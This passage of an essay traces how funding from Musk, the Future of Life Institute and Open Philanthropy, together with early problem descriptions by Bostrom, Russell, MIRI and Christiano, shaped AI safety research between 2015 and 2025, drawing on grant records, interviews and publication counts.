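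Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the summer before Musk's donation. Musk had recommended it publicly in August 2014, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had other reasons to think about the subject, since he had been an early investor in DeepMind and could see how fast its work was moving. Still, the book probably influenced him, because it gave him an argument that the danger was large and that people should start work early.

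The grants don't follow Bostrom's argument very closely. One paid for Fallenstein's mathematics at MIRI. Others went to researchers at Berkeley and Oxford who wanted machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and to a group at Carnegie Mellon that wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Others funded projects on the economy and on human control of autonomous weapons. The largest, $1.5 million, set up a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre to study strategy and policy.

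This variety matches the research priorities document that accompanied the letter, which discussed employment and the laws of war as well as intelligence explosions. The document was broad enough to justify almost any of the awards, and it is hard to name a project that it ruled out. It seems that Bostrom's description helped bring in the money and that the institute then spent it on research reflecting nearly every description of the problem.

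One round of grants may account for most of the field's growth in 2016. AI Impacts' survey assumed that the recipients would spend nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. On that assumption, $7 million in grants would have added about $2.6 million in 2016, when the whole field grew by $3.3 million.

One of the grants also paid for part of Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so in that case the money came before the description. The donor was worried about superintelligence, but the paper argued for studying ordinary accidents, and other funders could then use it as a guide.

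### A respected professor and a leading laboratory

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or roughly $1.1 million a year, twice what it gave MIRI that summer. Russell's description of the problem was nearly two years old by then, and the funder knew it well.

But Open Philanthropy's published reasons had more to do with Russell's position than with his theory. It wanted to establish AI safety as an academic subject and make it easier for students and researchers to enter the field. A centre at a leading university, run by Russell, whose textbook was the standard one, would help with both whether or not assistance games turned out to be the right approach.

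Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. It also mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour.

Researchers offer some support for this. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics had felt the suspicion one has of "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". But she was speaking in 2025, about the alignment community in general. Dewey had also doubted that MIRI's manner could fully explain the lack of interest in its theory.

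Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem, and knew that MIRI had written about it in detail as early as 2001. Its advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this work. This is the clearest case of a funder naming a description of the problem as a reason for a grant. The grant rewarded MIRI for having described the problem, but Open Philanthropy still doubted the research that MIRI thought should follow from the description. It took the problem seriously partly because of MIRI, but gave more money to a man who could explain the problem to professors.

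In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, paid at about $10 million a year. That annual amount was nearly as much as the $10.5 million Farquhar had forecast for the entire field a month earlier, although OpenAI did not spend all of its money on safety. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the extra money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he could influence how a likely leader in AI approached safety and governance.

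This fits the argument Christiano had published four months earlier, that someone might build very powerful AI with existing methods and that safety researchers therefore needed to be where people were training the largest models. In 2016, Open Philanthropy and its advisers also described an intuition that safety research was most promising when "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research". But someone could want a seat on the board of an important company without ever having read Christiano. Making the grant required a belief about where people would build advanced AI, but hardly any about what made alignment difficult.

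Personal ties are another possible explanation for the grant, and Open Philanthropy disclosed them. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships don't show that the grant was a favour, but Karnofsky probably heard the case for working at laboratories in conversation as well as in papers, and outsiders could not separate the effect of the argument from the effect of his trust in the people who made it.

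### The reviewers who had written the alternative

Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research in 2016, and their judgement contributed to its decision not to give MIRI a larger grant. All four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". MIRI (2016) noted this when it announced the $500,000 grant it received, and reported that Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work related to the paper.

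The paper appeared in June, and by September a large funder had named it as something it wanted to support. By dates alone, this is the best evidence that a description guided money, but four of the paper's six authors were already advising that funder. Amodei and Steinhardt had also made similar arguments to Karnofsky in 2013, in the strategy conversation with MIRI, almost three years before they published the paper. It may have influenced what other researchers worked on, but Karnofsky can't have learned much from it.

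The overlap may also have made the reviews unfair, since researchers with one programme were judging another that might compete with it for money. Two facts make this concern look less serious. The outside reviewers had no such programme to protect and were mostly unimpressed too. And Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest and had his own approach to promote, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

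Open Philanthropy would also have struggled to find different advisers. Only around a dozen people worked full time at the main technical groups, and anyone who knew the subject well enough to judge MIRI had probably written about it, applied for the same grants or worked with MIRI.

The chosen advisers shared a preference for experiments with machine learning, though, and that preference did not come from the review. Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. It thought such experience mattered, and described this view as an intuition. It is hard to know whether Open Philanthropy chose these advisers because it already held this view or came to hold it because of them.

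### What the laboratories had to work with

The laboratories' choice of topics should be easier to explain, because the people who described the problem often did the work themselves. Christiano argued in November 2016 for aligning existing training methods, and by June 2017 he and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were publishing experiments that did so. His description came first, and he believed it. But a researcher may give sincere reasons for a project he would have done anyway. Christiano was moving to a laboratory that trained reinforcement learners, where he could study human feedback.

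Commercial pressure was probably weaker at that time than it later became. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from it and there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use. Around 2022, the leading laboratories became stricter about what their staff could publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described lawyers and communications staff checking papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A laboratory's choice of safety topics in 2018 is therefore better evidence of what its researchers believed than its choice in 2025 is.

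The success of deep learning is a stronger rival explanation. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, nine complained that the field had relied too much on abstract argument, and two of those nine singled out MIRI's use of idealised models such as AIXI. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, defended the old approach, saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, so theory was the best they could do. He said experiments looked very good to him now but had "looked way less good three, four years ago".

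According to Hubinger, people changed what they worked on because better experiments became possible, not because one description proved more convincing than another. MIRI's decisions in 2016 partly support this, since the institute added a machine-learning agenda while its director still thought missing theory was the main problem.

Deep learning can't be the whole explanation. MIRI was doing theory in 2015 and 2016, when other researchers were already training capable game-playing systems and proposing experiments on them. Thousands of people had access to neural networks in those years, but hardly any used them to study alignment. Deep learning explains what experiments were possible, but not why a few people wanted to test whether a system would tamper with its own reward. They needed some reason to think such behaviour would matter in a more powerful system, and the early descriptions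 had given them one.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, fits none of the descriptions very well. Amodei had stressed transparency in 2013, but no early description made interpretability the first task. By 2025 it had become one of the field's most popular topics. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the interest in one branch of it misguided and attributed that interest to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. In a more lighthearted 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the interest by noting that students need advisers and funders "need grant recipients."

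### Counting the papers

The available publication counts don't sort papers finely enough to show whether researchers moved from one topic to another. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), collected research on the safety of transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find every formal paper that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had produced since 2016, and found about 360.

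They divided these into technical work and work on subjects such as policy and forecasting. Logical uncertainty and human feedback both count as technical, so a complete shift from one to the other wouldn't affect the totals.

Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain why the 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020. When papers from everyone else were included, the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82, and when blog posts and similar writing were added, the total rose from 125 to 161. The pandemic may have had some effect, or recent papers may not yet have reached the database. Riedel and Deibel warned readers not to draw strong conclusions.

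The main count lists Russell's centre, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI, the largest technical research group at the end of 2016, is not among them. But MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private, and the count excludes web forums, where much theoretical work appeared. The count's dates can also mislead. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, had circulated since at least 2017 but is counted under 2020, when a journal published it.

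Riedel and Deibel left a paper out of their database if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about advanced AI. This rule is sensible for donors who want to know what the field has produced, but it means the database can't show how much that concern changed research in general. If a description of the problem persuaded someone to do work that another laboratory would have done anyway, the paper's inclusion might depend on how its introduction described the motive.

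In 2022 another group collected alignment research from papers and online forums and analysed it for recurring topics. They found several subfields growing at the same time rather than one replacing another. They also used the collection to train a program that could recognise relevant articles they had missed. Such a program is good at finding work that resembles what the field already writes, but it would probably miss work on the same problem that uses different terms.

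By 2025 the word "alignment" in academic papers referred mostly to language models. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) used keyword searches to count papers and classed 82.9 per cent of that year's alignment publications as "general alignment", which it associates with improving a single overall score. Its three smaller categories, which include work on conflicting values and uncertainty about what users want, had still grown three- to fourfold since 2022. The searches for those three categories required a mention of large language models, so a paper on Löb's theorem would not have appeared in any of them.

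If anything, these figures support Christiano's description, since he proposed something close to training models towards a score learned from people. But most of these papers came after ChatGPT had made the method famous. A doctoral student could have chosen the topic in 2024 knowing only that companies were hiring and conferences accepted such work.

### Friends, fortunes and fan fiction

Descriptions of the problem may have decided which cause these donors preferred, but some of the money arrived for reasons that had little to do with research. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were the main funders of the early organisations, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, and Thiel's last donation in the area seems to have been in 2015. In 2017 several people who had become rich through cryptocurrency gave to MIRI. Tallinn's giving rose to $15–20 million in 2021, largely because the price of the cryptocurrency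 Ethereum had risen after he pledged part of his wealth.

Large donors can also change how they make grant decisions. Open Philanthropy set the amount of a later MIRI grant, $2,652,500 over two years, by combining the judgements of a committee on effective altruism. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million towards the field since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. When one organisation provides so much of a field's money, its staff's opinions about good research can matter more than any published agenda.

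In a 2024 study of the culture behind these choices, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruism, the study of existential risk and related interests had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They supported this by analysing online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites their account of a culture that drives much current research and policy.

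Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and, in her spare time, reads forum posts about making language models safer. The book may influence her, but she chooses her career because of discussions in the group and online about how to do the most good.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth. Their evidence can therefore show that safety researchers learn from and recruit one another, but not that they do so more than researchers elsewhere. Most of their material also comes from the 2020s, after a much smaller group had made the funding decisions of 2015 to 2017.

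Insiders have made similar criticisms. Eight of the 17 researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members were too willing to adopt the opinions of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. The interviewer sought a range of opinions but could not get anyone then at MIRI to take part, so the numbers show only that these complaints were common.

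If people do defer in this way, the descriptions had a good deal of influence, though not always the kind their authors wanted. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to enter the field. He persuaded them that the problem was serious, but most of them went on to work on something other than the theory he considered essential.

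The largest sums went to building AI. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the interviewed researchers thought the existence of these companies was probably bad for the world, because competition between them may bring advanced AI sooner and encourage them to cut corners. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm by letting the public see what AI could do. Daniel Filan compared the situation to three large oil companies founded by people who were very worried about climate change.
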